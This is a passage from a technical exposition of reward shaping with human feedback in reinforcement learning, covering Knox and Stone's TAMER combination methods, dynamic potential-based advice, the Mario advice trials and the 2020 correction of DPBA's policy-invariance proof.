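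Control sharing is a cruder version of the same idea. Either TAMER or the Sarsa(λ) agent alone chooses each action, and the Sarsa(λ) agent learns from the outcome in both cases. By the 35th episode, TAMER chooses about half of the actions.

### Results in mountain car

Knox and Stone ran each combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes. They also varied the agent's starting Q-values. An optimistic agent started with all of them at 0, which is too high in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. A pessimistic agent started at about −120, roughly the return of a good policy from the most difficult states. Knox and Stone tuned the learning parameters separately for each.

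Without human feedback, the optimistic agent collected more reward over the whole run than the pessimistic one, but with feedback, pessimism worked better for nearly every method. An optimistic agent's estimates can only fall, so an action the trainer recommends loses value each time the agent tries it, while neglected actions keep their inflated values. The agent can correct those values only by trying the actions the trainer advised against. A pessimistic agent mostly avoids this problem because its low initial estimates can rise when it tries an action that is part of a good policy.

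Action biasing with pessimistic starting values earned the highest total reward under both models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods earned more total reward than the best TAMER model alone. Adding Ĥ to the reward also beat plain Sarsa(λ) with either set of starting values, and Q augmentation did so with pessimistic ones. Using Ĥ as an extra feature made learning worse throughout. The extra action helped with the best model but made learning much worse with the middling one.

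The advantage was in final performance as well as speed. Plain Sarsa(λ) agents that continued for 1,000 episodes averaged −102.8 (optimistic) and −98.8 (pessimistic) over the last hundred, and nearly all the successful pessimistic combinations had done better than that after 500. By the last hundred of those 500 episodes, a weight that shrank by 2% each episode had fallen to less than a three-thousandth of its initial value, so the trainers influenced the final policy mainly through what the agent had learned earlier under their guidance.

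Knox and Stone noticed that three of the four methods that beat Sarsa(λ) on both total and final reward used a shrinking weight, and that none of the worst four did. This is weak evidence that shrinking the weight helps, because the methods differed in many other ways. For most methods, Knox and Stone tried four to six weights, each a power of ten, and reported the best. Method 1 may therefore look safer than it is, since a weight large enough to make going in loops rewarding would probably have done badly and been left out of the reported results.

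### The potential that hardly mattered

Method 8 tried to use Ĥ in the form that Ng and colleagues had proved safe. It defines the potential of a state as the approval that the model predicts for the best action there:

Φ(s) = maxₐ Ĥ(s,a)

Taking the maximum is reasonable because a state's value under the best policy is its highest action value, and that value makes an excellent potential. So if Ĥ resembled the true action values, Φ would be close to ideal.

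The paper prints the new reward as

R′(sₜ,a) = R(s,a) + constant × [Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)]

The standard form would be

R′(sₜ,a) = R(s,a) + constant × [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]

The printed version omits the discount factor and refers to the previous state. Without γ, the potentials no longer cancel for an agent that discounts. In the corridor from the previous section, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent would earn 1 for stepping to B and lose 1 for stepping back. One lap would give 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and shuttling forever would give about 0.5 instead of 0. That is too little to matter in the corridor, but the constant multiplies it. At a constant of 100, the agent would get about 50 for shuttling and 10.9 for finishing, so the positive circuit returns.

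If γ is 1, the missing factor changes nothing. Knox and Stone tuned the discount factor along with the agent's other parameters but did not report its value in the paper. In mountain car, the penalty of 1 per step also makes loops less attractive.

The choice of states is a separate problem. Read literally, the formula rewards action a for a change that happened before the agent chose a. Every action in sₜ would get the same shaping reward, and the action that caused the change would get credit for it only through later updates. This may be just a slip of notation, and the program itself may have given the reward at the right time. Elsewhere the paper writes the condition of Ng and colleagues as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which has the states in the right order but again omits γ.

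Method 8 had the least influence of the eight. It produced a small improvement with the best trainer's model and almost none with the middling one. Knox and Stone suggest that an agent can learn from human feedback which action is better in a given state, but can learn little about which states are better.

For example, suppose a trainer gives 1 for the right action and −1 for a wrong one in every state, and Ĥ learns this perfectly. An agent that follows Ĥ will never make a mistake. But the maximum of Ĥ over actions is 1 in every state, so the potential is constant and the shaping reward in the printed formula is always zero. Method 8 can only help if the trainer gives more praise for a good action in a good state than in a bad one.

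The other results fit this explanation. The same two models helped when they directly influenced the agent's choice of action, so they did contain knowledge about the task. Ho and colleagues' finding that people use reward to say "that was right" also fits the explanation, and some later methods treat feedback as an advantage, a quantity that compares actions only within a state.

However, TAMER's model may be partly at fault, not just the feedback. TAMER only needs to rank actions correctly within each state, and nothing in its design makes predictions comparable between states. If the weights start at zero and the trainer rarely comments on some region, predictions there stay near zero however good the region is. The maximum of Ĥ could then depend as much on where the trainer gave feedback as on how close the car was to success. Trainers may also become stricter as the agent improves, which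 would lower the scores of states it reaches late in training.

Knox and Stone caution that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER. A TAMER agent doesn't use information about the relative value of states, so a trainer who praised more strongly near the hilltop would have seen no benefit. Such adaptation is plausible because the frog trainers in the previous section changed their balance of praise and punishment with the agent's discount factor. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues) likewise starts from the idea that an agent's behaviour can affect the amount and quality of the feedback it gets. A trainer working with an agent that did use state values might have produced a better potential.

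Comparing Φ with the number of steps a good policy needs from each state would have tested the explanation directly. Without that comparison, the result shows only that the maximum of a TAMER model made a poor potential in one task with two trainers. Human feedback in general may still contain information about states.

### Guiding choices or changing rewards

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, kept the four most successful methods and dropped the rest, including Method 8. They called Method 1 "reward shaping", although it adds Ĥ itself rather than a change in potential. They repeated the mountain-car experiment with a new version of the program and added cart-pole, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step the pole was near vertical. One of the two researchers trained the model for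 cart-pole.

A fully successful method had to beat both plain Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER model alone, in total reward and in end-of-run performance. Action biasing and control sharing met all four conditions in both tasks. Q augmentation met them in cart-pole but did significantly worse than those two. Adding Ĥ to the reward made no significant difference in cart-pole, even at the best weight.

Positive circuits probably didn't cause that last result. The goal in cart-pole is to keep the pole up for as long as possible, so an agent that does this to collect praise is still doing the task. Knox and Stone attribute the result to extra reward affecting exploration only indirectly. The agent has to experience the reward and update its estimates before it acts differently, and those estimates then mix the trainer's opinion with the value of the task. Action biasing and control sharing affect the next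 action immediately and let the agent learn accurate values from experience.

The 2010 study compared the methods at their best weights, which someone starting on a new task would not know. In 2012 Knox and Stone tested a range of weights and asked how badly each method did at its worst, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether any weight worked in both tasks. As in 2010, action biasing and control sharing did best, with no clear winner between them, followed by Q augmentation and then added reward.

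Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with the updates to Q. Q augmentation does both and finished in the middle, but it was also the only one of the four whose weight didn't shrink, which may explain part of the gap. The evidence is also limited to two small tasks and three models of trainers. Other work offers some support. According to Knox and Stone, Sridharan found that action biasing helped in a simulated football exercise with three players against two, using a larger weight when Ĥ and Q agreed more on the best action. PIES, a method from 2020, also uses advice only in the choice of action and fades it out.

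### Q augmentation as look-ahead advice

Knox and Stone point out that Q augmentation is equivalent, under certain conditions, to the look-ahead advice of Wiewiora and colleagues, with Ĥ as the action potential.

The equivalence follows from writing out the update. Q augmentation replaces Q with Q + βĤ everywhere, where β is the constant weight. The bracket in Sarsa's rule becomes

r + γ[Q(s′,a′) + βĤ(s′,a′)] − [Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a)]

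Collecting the terms with Ĥ gives

r + [γβĤ(s′,a′) − βĤ(s,a)] + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The part in square brackets is the shaping reward of look-ahead advice, with Φ(s,a) = βĤ(s,a). Q augmentation also adds βĤ to Q when the agent chooses an action, which is the correction look-ahead advice requires. So the two methods change Q by the same amount and choose actions in the same way.

Knox and Stone state three conditions. The program must use Ĥ as the potential, the numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the rule for choosing actions must give the same result when every action value in a state rises by the same amount, as ε-greedy and softmax do. The rearrangement above also requires Ĥ to stay fixed, as it did in these experiments. Their tasks don't meet the second condition, because the car's position and speed vary continuously, and Knox and Stone call the two methods only "nearly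 equivalent" in discussing the results.

The studies therefore tested two potentials made from the same kind of model. Method 8 took the maximum over actions and had little effect, while Q augmentation kept a separate number for each action and clearly helped. This difference is probably the best evidence in the two papers that feedback mostly ranks actions. The comparison isn't exact, because Method 8's printed formula differs from the standard one and only Q augmentation applies Ĥ directly to the choice of action.

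It also shows how Q augmentation and action biasing differ when the trainer is wrong. Suppose pushing is worth 10 and pulling 8, but the trainer's advice adds 5 to pulling. With Q augmentation, the learned value of pulling settles at 8 − 5 = 3. Adding the 5 back gives 8, so the agent correctly pushes. With action biasing, the learned value of pulling is 8, and the bias at its initial weight raises it to 13. The agent keeps pulling until the weight falls below two fifths of its initial value.

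Q augmentation can therefore keep its weight indefinitely, while action biasing needs a schedule for reducing its weight. But action biasing doesn't require Q to learn an offset that cancels the trainer's opinion, and this advantage seems to have outweighed the need for a schedule in these experiments.

### Training while the agent learns

In all the experiments so far, the trainer had finished before the agent received any environment reward. Knox and Stone also wanted people to be able to step in at any time, such as when an agent that is already learning picks up a bad habit. A weight that shrinks after each episode doesn't work for this, because it may be close to zero when the trainer steps in. It is also the same in every situation, although the trainer may have commented on only a few.

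They replaced it with a weight that depends on how recently the trainer taught the agent in similar situations. The program keeps a trace, a number between 0 and 1, for each feature. During training, the traces of the features that describe the current situation rise. At other times, all traces decay. The weight on Ĥ is a constant multiplied by the average trace of the current features, weighted by feature strength. For example, if two features have strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 and traces of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.74. With the constant of 100 that Knox and Stone used for action biasing in mountain car, Ĥ gets a weight of 74. It would get almost no weight in a situation far from any recent training.

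The two researchers tested action biasing and control sharing in this form, with one of them as the trainer. In mountain car, training lasted 16 episodes from the start or 12 episodes after the agent had learned alone for 20. In cart-pole, it lasted 12 episodes from the start or 8 episodes after the agent had learned alone for 25. Each run needed its own training session of about 8 or 15 minutes, so there were only three runs for each combination of method, task and starting time.

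Every combination did better on average than plain Sarsa(λ). Even control sharing in cart-pole with a late start, the least clear case, earned almost twice as much reward. Knox and Stone acknowledge that the groups are too small to show statistical significance.

Training from the start gave more reward over the whole run. Knox and Stone also tested whether a trainer who arrives late should build on what the agent has learned or start over. Counting only the episodes from the beginning of training, the agents with prior learning did better in three of four comparisons and about as well in the fourth, despite having fewer training episodes. Knox and Stone call this conclusive, which seems too strong for three runs per group.

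Knox and Stone do not prove that this arrangement preserves the best policy, and they doubt that anyone could prove the method correct without fragile assumptions about the trainer. When training stops, the traces decay and the agent gradually returns to learning from environment reward alone.

This experiment did not include Q augmentation, and a live trainer would have created a new problem for it. Suppose Ĥ predicts 0.2 for the agent's next action, so the program credits the previous step with γ × 0.2. The trainer then presses the approval key, and the prediction rises to 0.6 before the next update, which subtracts 0.6. The two terms should cancel once the return discounts the second, but they leave a penalty of 0.4 for an action the trainer has just praised. The penalties stop only when Ĥ stops changing. To avoid them during training, the program would have to use Devlin and Kudenko's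 dynamic form and store the value each potential had when the agent reached that state.

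## Converting any advice into a potential: dynamic potential-based advice and the Mario trials

Suppose a teacher praises action a in state s, and the program has to turn this praise into an action potential. The obvious way is to set Φ(s,a) to 1 for the praised action and leave every other potential at 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that repeats the action and then does something else receives a shaping reward of

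F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = 0 − 1 = −1

So the agent loses 1 for doing what the teacher praised. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* to motivate a different approach. The teacher could fix the potential by also assigning a value to the next state-action pair. If Φ(s′,a′) were 2, the praised action would earn 2 − 1 = 1. But if the next action deserved praise too, the one after it would need a potential of 3, and so on, so the teacher would have to know where every action leads.

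The look-ahead advice of Wiewiora and colleagues partly makes up for the loss when the agent chooses an action, but the reward itself still discourages the praised action. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let a teacher specify the shaping reward directly and have the program find a potential that produces it. They treat this as a separate problem from finding the potential that speeds up learning most.

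### Learning the potential from the advice

Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), starts from an advice reward R†, which can be any function that assigns a bounded number to each state and action. The program looks for a potential whose shaping reward equals the advice:

γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a)

Rearranging this gives

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′)

Action values satisfy an equation of the same form, in which the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next action. So Φ is the action value in an imaginary task whose reward is the advice with its sign reversed, and a program can learn Φ the same way it learns Q.

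The minus sign is correct even though it gives praised actions negative potentials, because the shaping reward depends only on how the potential changes. Suppose the agent takes three praised actions and then reaches the goal, again without discounting. Each action's potential is minus the total praise from that action onward, so the potentials are −3, −2 and −1, and the goal has 0. Each action raises the potential by 1, which is the praise the teacher gave. With the opposite sign, the potentials would be 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each praised action would earn a shaping reward of −1.

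The program doesn't know these potentials at the start, so it learns them while the agent learns the task. After the agent has taken action a in state s, reached s′ and chosen its next action a′, the program first updates the potential:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β [ −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ]

Here β is the learning rate for the potential. The program then calculates the shaping reward:

F = γΦ_new(s′,a′) − Φ_old(s,a)

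"Old" and "new" mean before and after the update. Finally, the program updates the action value with the environment reward r and the shaping reward together:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + F + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The agent chooses a′ from Q, and both updates use that same a′, so the potential has no separate policy. It measures how much future praise the agent will receive if the agent keeps behaving as it does now.

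Using old and new values follows Devlin and Kudenko's dynamic form, so the terms still cancel even as the potential changes. Harutyunyan and colleagues extended that form from states to state-action pairs. This adds little memory and computation, since the program only stores a second set of values like those for Q and makes one more update per step.

### What the agent receives

Consider again the teacher who approves of every action with a 1, with γ at 0.99. Approval used directly as the potential gave the agent a small penalty at each step. Under DPBA, the potential of every action settles at −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100, and the shaping reward becomes

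0.99 × (−100) − (−100) = 1

The agent now gets the approval that the teacher gave.

When praise differs between actions, the shaping reward on a single step can differ from the advice. In the corridor from A through B to G, the trainer praises only steps towards the goal. Suppose the program has learned the potential from an agent that nearly always walks straight to G. Stepping right from B then has a potential of −1, and stepping right from A has a potential of −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99. If the agent steps right from A and then again from B, the first step earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) + 1.99 = 1, as the trainer intended.

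The agent might instead step right from A and then, unusually, left from B. The left step earns no praise but brings the agent back to A, so its potential is 0.99 × (−1.99), or about −1.97. The shaping reward for the first step is then only 0.99 × (−1.97) + 1.99, or about 0.04, although the trainer would have given 1 for that step whichever way the agent went from B.

The general formula, once the potential has settled, is

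F = R†(s,a) + γ [ Φ(s′,a′) − average Φ(s′,a′) ]

The average covers all possible next states and actions, weighted by their probabilities. The term in brackets is the difference between what did follow and this average. These differences cancel out in the long run, so the average shaping reward for taking a in s is R†(s,a), which is what it means for DPBA to reproduce the advice "in expectation".

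Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the extra term as encouraging transitions that are better than expected. That description is easy to misread, because the program learns Φ from advice with its sign reversed, so a next action with a higher potential than average is expected to bring less praise. In the corridor, the agent that turned back had more praise to come, so it received a smaller shaping reward for the step before.

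The formula doesn't hold while the potential is still changing. If all potentials start at zero, the agent usually gets no shaping reward for the first praised action, because both potentials in F are still zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and the next action's potential stays at zero. The first press lowers the praised action's potential to −0.1, so the agent earns 0.1 when it repeats the action. If the teacher praises it again each time, the following rewards are 0.19, 0.27 and so on, and the agent has to repeat the action more than 20 times before it gets over 90% of the intended reward. If the potential learns slowly, the training session may end before DPBA has delivered much of the advice.

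Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the usual cancellation keeps a shaping reward that matches the advice from bringing back the positive cycles that the advice rewards. In their derivation, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of learning. If all potentials start at zero, this sum is zero, so the agent can choose the action with the highest Q without any correction. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) later showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this proof of policy invariance is wrong, and Bahrpeyma now lists DPBA among the methods without a guarantee. The error in the proof does not change the scores measured in the 2015 experiments.

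### Why the potential must learn faster

The potential Φ estimates the future praise the agent would receive under its current policy, and that policy changes whenever Q changes. If Q changed as fast as Φ, the program would always be estimating praise for a policy the agent no longer followed, and the shaping reward would contain the resulting errors as well as the advice.

Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore require the learning rate for Q to become negligible compared with the rate for Φ:

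α / β → 0

If the potential is learned faster than the policy, the policy looks almost fixed while the potential settles, and the potential looks almost settled while the agent learns the task. The paper cites a known mathematical result on pairs of processes that learn at different speeds, but omits the detailed proof. The difference in speed is needed only for the shaping reward to reproduce the advice. The paper's argument for policy invariance relies on terms cancelling and doesn't depend on the potential settling.

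The experiments used a constant β and an α that started at 0.05 and was repeatedly multiplied by 0.999. The ratio α/β therefore shrank towards zero, which met the special condition for DPBA. But the schedule did not meet the standard conditions for Sarsa to find the correct values, which also apply. Those require the learning rates to add up to a total that grows without limit, and here the total is finite, at 0.05 / 0.001 = 50.

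The analysis also assumes that the advice has a fixed average for each state and action, which isn't true when people become stricter during training or contradict themselves. Harutyunyan and colleagues left inconsistent human advice for later work. They expected simple advice to work best, because the potential can capture it sooner, and they preferred signals that are all positive or all negative. Their experiments used the same positive number for every encouraged action. A designer could give some actions a larger number, or learn a separate potential for each kind of advice.

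### Right and down on a grid

The first experiment was a small version of Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle problem. An agent started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner by moving up, down, left or right. The environment gave a positive reward at the goal and zero elsewhere, and an episode ended after 10,000 steps if the agent hadn't arrived. The advice gave 1 for every move right or down, regardless of position.

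The advice is good, because every shortest route consists only of such moves, but adding it directly to the environment reward is dangerous. With the discount factor of 0.99, the 38 moves of a shortest route earn about 31.7 in advice. The goal adds about 0.7 if its reward is 1, the value that Behboudian and colleagues give. Alternating between right and left forever earns about 50.3, as shuttling did in the corridor. If a move into the wall leaves the agent where it is, an agent at the right-hand edge that keeps trying to go right earns about 100.

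Harutyunyan and colleagues compared a Sarsa agent without advice, one with the advice added directly to its reward, and one with DPBA. Each agent learned for 100 episodes in each of 50 independent runs and took a random action 10% of the time. The agent with direct advice got worse as training went on, because it found a cycle that yielded net positive reward and stopped pursuing the goal. The DPBA agent received the same advice and learned much faster than the agent without any.

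Harutyunyan and colleagues left out another obvious comparison, a fixed potential equal to the agent's column number plus its row number. They acknowledge that it would have helped more at the beginning, because the agent wouldn't have had to learn it. But it requires someone to assign a number to each position, and the experiment was about using advice on actions. When Behboudian and colleagues repeated the grid test with the same settings and 50 runs, the DPBA agent again learned faster than plain Sarsa.

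### Five ways to balance a pole

The second experiment used a version of cart-pole. The pole counted as fallen when it leaned more than 45 degrees, and an episode ended successfully after 10,000 steps. The ends of the track were soft, so the cart couldn't crash into them. The environment penalised a fallen pole and gave no other reward.

The advice gave 0.1 whenever the agent pushed the cart in the direction in which the pole was leaning. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested five variants:

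- The first agent received no advice.
- The second received the advice directly as extra reward.
- The third used the advice as an action potential, which is the naive translation again. They call this "myopic", because such a potential contains only the advice for the current action.
- The fourth used a fixed potential that fell with the square of the pole's angle. This needs exact information about the state, which an outside observer may not have.
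- The fifth used DPBA.

Each variant ran 50 times for 100 episodes. The discount factor affected the variants differently, so Harutyunyan and colleagues tuned it separately for each and also compared them all at 0.8, the best value for the agent without advice. The table gives the average number of steps per episode.

| Variant | Best γ | All episodes, best γ | Last ten, best γ | All episodes, γ = 0.8 | Last ten, γ = 0.8 |
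|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.8 | 3,122 | 5,115 | 3,122 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 6,821 | 9,511 | 3,405 | 6,357 |
| Advice as potential | 0.99 | 3,963 | 8,618 | 66 | 80 |
| Pole angle as potential | 0.99 | 8,292 | 9,860 | 2,118 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,181 | 9,982 | 5,228 | 8,662 |

DPBA had the highest average in every column. With its best discount factor, it balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes. Harutyunyan and colleagues also say it had the lowest variance in both comparisons, but their standard errors only partly support this. At γ = 0.8, three of the other variants had a smaller standard error over all episodes.

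Adding the advice directly to the reward did far less damage here than on the grid, since an agent that prolongs the episode to collect praise also keeps the pole up. But it still changes the best policy. An agent that held the pole perfectly upright would do the original task as well as possible but receive no praise, because the pole wouldn't be leaning either way. With the advice added, the agent would earn more reward by letting the pole wobble.

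The third variant depended most on the discount factor, and at 0.8 it kept the pole up for only 80 steps even at the end of training. This could be because the agent didn't add the potential back when choosing actions, which would make every advised action look worse by 0.1. Suppose that a fall gives a reward of −1. At γ = 0.99, the fall outweighs 0.1 up to 229 steps in advance, so the agent would have plenty of time to act on it. At γ = 0.8, the fall outweighs 0.1 only within about ten steps, and until then the agent would prefer to push the cart the wrong way. If the agent did add the potential back, a fixed potential should act roughly like a small change in starting values, which would be unlikely to reduce 5,115 steps to 80.

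DPBA's best discount factor, 0.4, is very low for a task where the goal is to avoid a distant failure. At that value, a penalty ten steps away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its full size. The agent must therefore have relied mostly on the shaping rewards until the pole was close to falling.

Harutyunyan and colleagues explain the low value by noting that, in their method, γ sets both how far ahead the agent looks for reward and how much future praise goes into each potential. A lower γ gives smaller potentials that settle sooner. It would normally make the agent shortsighted, but they argue that this matters less when shaping gives useful feedback at every step. They cite Ng's proof, in his doctoral thesis, that a good potential reduces how far ahead an agent needs to look.

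This explanation is reasonable, but it complicates the comparison. In theory the discount factor is part of the task, so agents with different discount factors are solving slightly different problems. The number of steps is still a fair measure of how well each agent balances a pole. In the stricter comparison, at a discount factor of 0.8, DPBA still had a large lead over directly added advice, at 5,228 steps to 3,405.

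The result also doesn't seem to depend on heavy discounting. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the test without discounting in a different version of cart-pole. The agent earned 1 for each step with the pole up, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps, ending early if the cart ran off the track. Because of these differences, the scores can't be compared directly, but over 30 runs the agent with DPBA again learned faster than plain Sarsa(λ).

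### Two minutes of advice for Mario

In both of these tasks, the advice came from a formula. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) applied the same method to advice from people who watched an agent play Infinite Mario, a public version of Super Mario Bros. The agent chose among 12 combinations of buttons. It gained points for actions such as killing enemies and collecting coins, and lost points for getting hurt or dying. Its description of the game used 7,072 features for each action, or 84,864 in all, compared with 400 positions on the grid. All action values started at zero, so the agent played almost at random at first.

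The teachers watched the first five episodes at full speed, with the agent making 25 decisions a second, and pressed a single key whenever they thought it had done something good. The agent then continued alone for another 95 episodes. The teachers pressed the key at about 1.5% of the steps, or about 45 times per trial. This implies that the advice phase lasted about 3,000 decisions, or two minutes of play.

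Harutyunyan and colleagues compared agents that received no advice with agents advised by experts or non-experts. Only the experts knew which features the agent used to describe the game, and some of the non-experts were also unfamiliar with Mario. Each score is an average over 21 runs, reported with its standard error.

| Teacher | Points in the advice phase | Points overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | −376 ± 51 | 470 ± 83 |
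| Non-experts | 401 ± 54 | 677 ± 60 |
| Experts | 402 ± 62 | 774 ± 47 |

In the advice phase, expert and non-expert teachers each improved the score by almost 780 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference. The overall gains were smaller and less certain, at 304 points for experts (about three standard errors) and 207 for non-experts (about two).

How long the benefit seems to have lasted depends on what the overall scores measure. The original paper labels the column "cumulative", but the numbers make more sense as averages per episode. If they are averages, agents taught by non-experts scored about 177 points more per episode than untaught agents after the advice stopped, and agents taught by experts scored about 279 more. If the scores were totals, the taught agents would have earned fewer points than the untaught ones over the last 95 episodes, which would be hard to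 reconcile with the conclusion that advice significantly improved learning.

Harutyunyan and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts and took this as a sign that the method tolerates advice of varying quality. The two groups scored almost the same during the advice phase. But over the whole run, the experts' agents were 97 points ahead, with a standard error of about 76, so experts may still have a fairly large advantage.

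More importantly, the demonstration compared advice only with no advice. It did not include agents that received the key presses directly as reward or used them for action biasing. The trials therefore show that a few dozen key presses can help an agent in a large task, but not that turning them into a potential caused the improvement.

The teachers had no key for disapproval. Harutyunyan and colleagues assumed that people who give only approval express punishment by staying silent, so the program treated each step without a key press as advice of zero. TAMER, by contrast, learns nothing from silence. Suppose a Mario teacher thought a certain jump was always good but pressed the key only one time in ten. DPBA would eventually learn a tenth of the intended reward for that jump. If the program had kept updating the potential after the fifth episode, the silence in the remaining 95 episodes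 would gradually have erased the advice.

Unlike TAMER, the program also didn't correct for the teacher's reaction time, and credited each press to whatever the agent was doing when it arrived. With the delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds that Knox and Stone assumed, the agent makes 5 to 15 more decisions before the press arrives. The program relied on Sarsa(λ)'s eligibility trace to pass weaker corrections back to earlier actions. If the trace lost 10% of its strength per step, an action taken ten steps before the press would receive about 35% of the correction, less than the later actions that the teacher hadn't yet had time to judge. Harutyunyan and colleagues treated the remaining error as noise.

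## Why the 2015 guarantee failed, and what replaced it

According to the 2015 proof for DPBA, advice of any kind would leave the best policy unchanged as long as every potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is false. The proof corrects the action values with the initial potential, when it should use the current one. Harutyunyan, who led the 2015 work, co-wrote the correction.

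### The wrong potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the shaping rewards from the agent's very first step, which gives −Φ₀(s,a), or minus the initial potential. That sum is right, but they then used it as the offset for every action value at every point in learning. An agent that has been running for a while compares the rewards it can still get from now on. Counted from time t, the shaping rewards are

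[γΦₜ₊₁(s′,a′) − Φₜ(s,a)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(s″,a″) − Φₜ₊₁(s′,a′)] + …

Everything cancels except one term, which is now −Φₜ(s,a). (As before, this requires bounded potentials and a potential of zero wherever an episode ends.) The shaped action value is therefore

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φₜ(s,a)

Suppose again that pushing is worth 10 and pulling 8. All potentials start at zero, which protects only the agent's first decision. The teacher then keeps praising pulling until DPBA has lowered pulling's potential to −5. The shaped values are now 10 for pushing and 8 + 5 = 13 for pulling, so a greedy agent pulls.

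Because of discounting, the shaping rewards can add up to zero from the first step and still favour pulling later on. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a thousand steps into learning counts for about 0.004% of its value when discounted back to the first step, so it barely affects the 2015 total. It still has its full value for the agent that is about to receive it.

### Why potentials over states escape

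Devlin and Kudenko's dynamic potentials don't have this problem because they depend on the state but not on the action. Their offset also changes over time, but at any given moment it is the same for every action in a state, so it can't change which action is best. The problem arises when a potential both changes over time and depends on the action.

| Potential | Shaped value of action a in state s | What the agent must add back when choosing |
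|---|---|---|
| Fixed, over states | Q(s,a) − Φ(s) | Nothing |
| Dynamic, over states | Q(s,a) − Φₜ(s) | Nothing |
| Fixed, over actions | Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a) | Φ(s,a) |
| Dynamic, over actions | Q(s,a) − Φₜ(s,a) | Φₜ(s,a) |

The mistake may have arisen because Φ₀ and Φₜ are the same when the action potential is fixed. Wiewiora and colleagues' correction adds the potential back, and anyone extending it to a changing potential has to choose which moment's potential to add.

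The table gives exact values, but a learning agent has only estimates. Suppose the agent last tried going left when the state's potential was 0, and stored a value of 8. The potential then rose to 5, and the agent learned that going right is worth 10, so it stored 10 − 5 = 5. Left now looks better, and its stored value won't start to fall towards 3 until the agent tries it again. With state potentials, this error fades once the potential stops changing, but a similar delay in updating values matters a good deal for the corrected version of DPBA.

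### Two claims in conflict

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed in 2015 that DPBA's shaping reward equals the advice in expectation and that it never changes the best policy. These claims cannot both be true in general. If the agent receives the advice on average, then on average it is learning the task whose reward is the environment reward plus the advice. DPBA must therefore change the best policy whenever adding the advice directly would change it. This argument is an inference from the 2015 results and is not part of the published correction.

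The corrected formula leads to the same conclusion, because once the potential has settled, −Φ(s,a) is the total praise the agent can expect from that action onwards. Subtracting Φ therefore adds all the future praise to the action's value, just as adding the advice to the reward would have done. When the teacher's advice conflicts with the original task, DPBA can deliver the advice faithfully or protect the task, but not both. The teachers' key presses in the Mario trials may therefore have changed which way of playing the agent ended up with.

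### Four squares and a bad teacher

None of the 2015 experiments used misleading advice, so they couldn't reveal the fault. Behboudian and colleagues built a small test that could, using a two-by-two grid. The potentials they report imply that the shortest route to the goal takes three moves: right, up and left. Reaching the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps, and γ is 0.3. A "bad expert" gives the agent 1 for moves that lead away from the goal.

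Suppose that the expert rewards the step back from the square next to the goal. An agent in that square can finish, which is worth 1. Or it can step back, return, step back again and so on, which earns 1, 0, 1, 0 without end:

1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 1.10

Shuttling is therefore slightly better than finishing. If the expert also rewards the next move back towards the start, the agent can do even better by retreating to the first two squares and shuttling between them, which is worth about 1.33.

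Knox and Stone had found that heavy discounting kept agents from circling for praise, but it doesn't help here because the praise for stepping back is as large as the reward for finishing and comes just as soon. The two options tie at γ = 0, and shuttling is worth more than finishing at any higher value. At γ = 0.99, shuttling would be worth about 50.

The agents learned with Sarsa and at first took random actions 10% of the time, a rate that fell to zero. For each kind of agent, Behboudian and colleagues tried four learning rates and reported the results for the best one, averaged over 50 runs. Plain Sarsa learned the shortest route, but DPBA never settled on it. To check whether the agent had stopped exploring too soon, they repeated the test with initial exploration rates of 30% and 50%, and DPBA still failed.

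The test of the 2015 method was fair even though the learning rate for the potential (0.5) was not much higher than the rate for Q (0.2). The 2015 analysis requires a much higher rate for the potential only to make the shaping reward match the advice, not to keep the best policy unchanged.

### Why the larger grid hid the fault

In the original 20 × 20 grid, where the teacher praised every move right or down, the agent that received the praise directly fell into a loop, while both research groups' DPBA agents headed for the goal. This difference is puzzling because, by the argument above, a DPBA agent with settled potentials has the same objective as an agent that gets the praise directly, and the best policy for that objective is to loop.

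Neither group explains this, so what follows is conjecture. A loop may cost the agent reward for as long as DPBA is still learning the loop's potential. If the agent takes action a in state s, goes round a loop of n steps and takes the same action again, the shaping rewards on that lap come to

γⁿΦ_later(s,a) − Φ_earlier(s,a)

When the potential is negative and has settled, this is positive, so the agent gains shaping reward by going around the loop. But praise lowers the potential. While the potential is falling, Φ_later is lower than Φ_earlier, and the total shaping reward for a lap can be negative.

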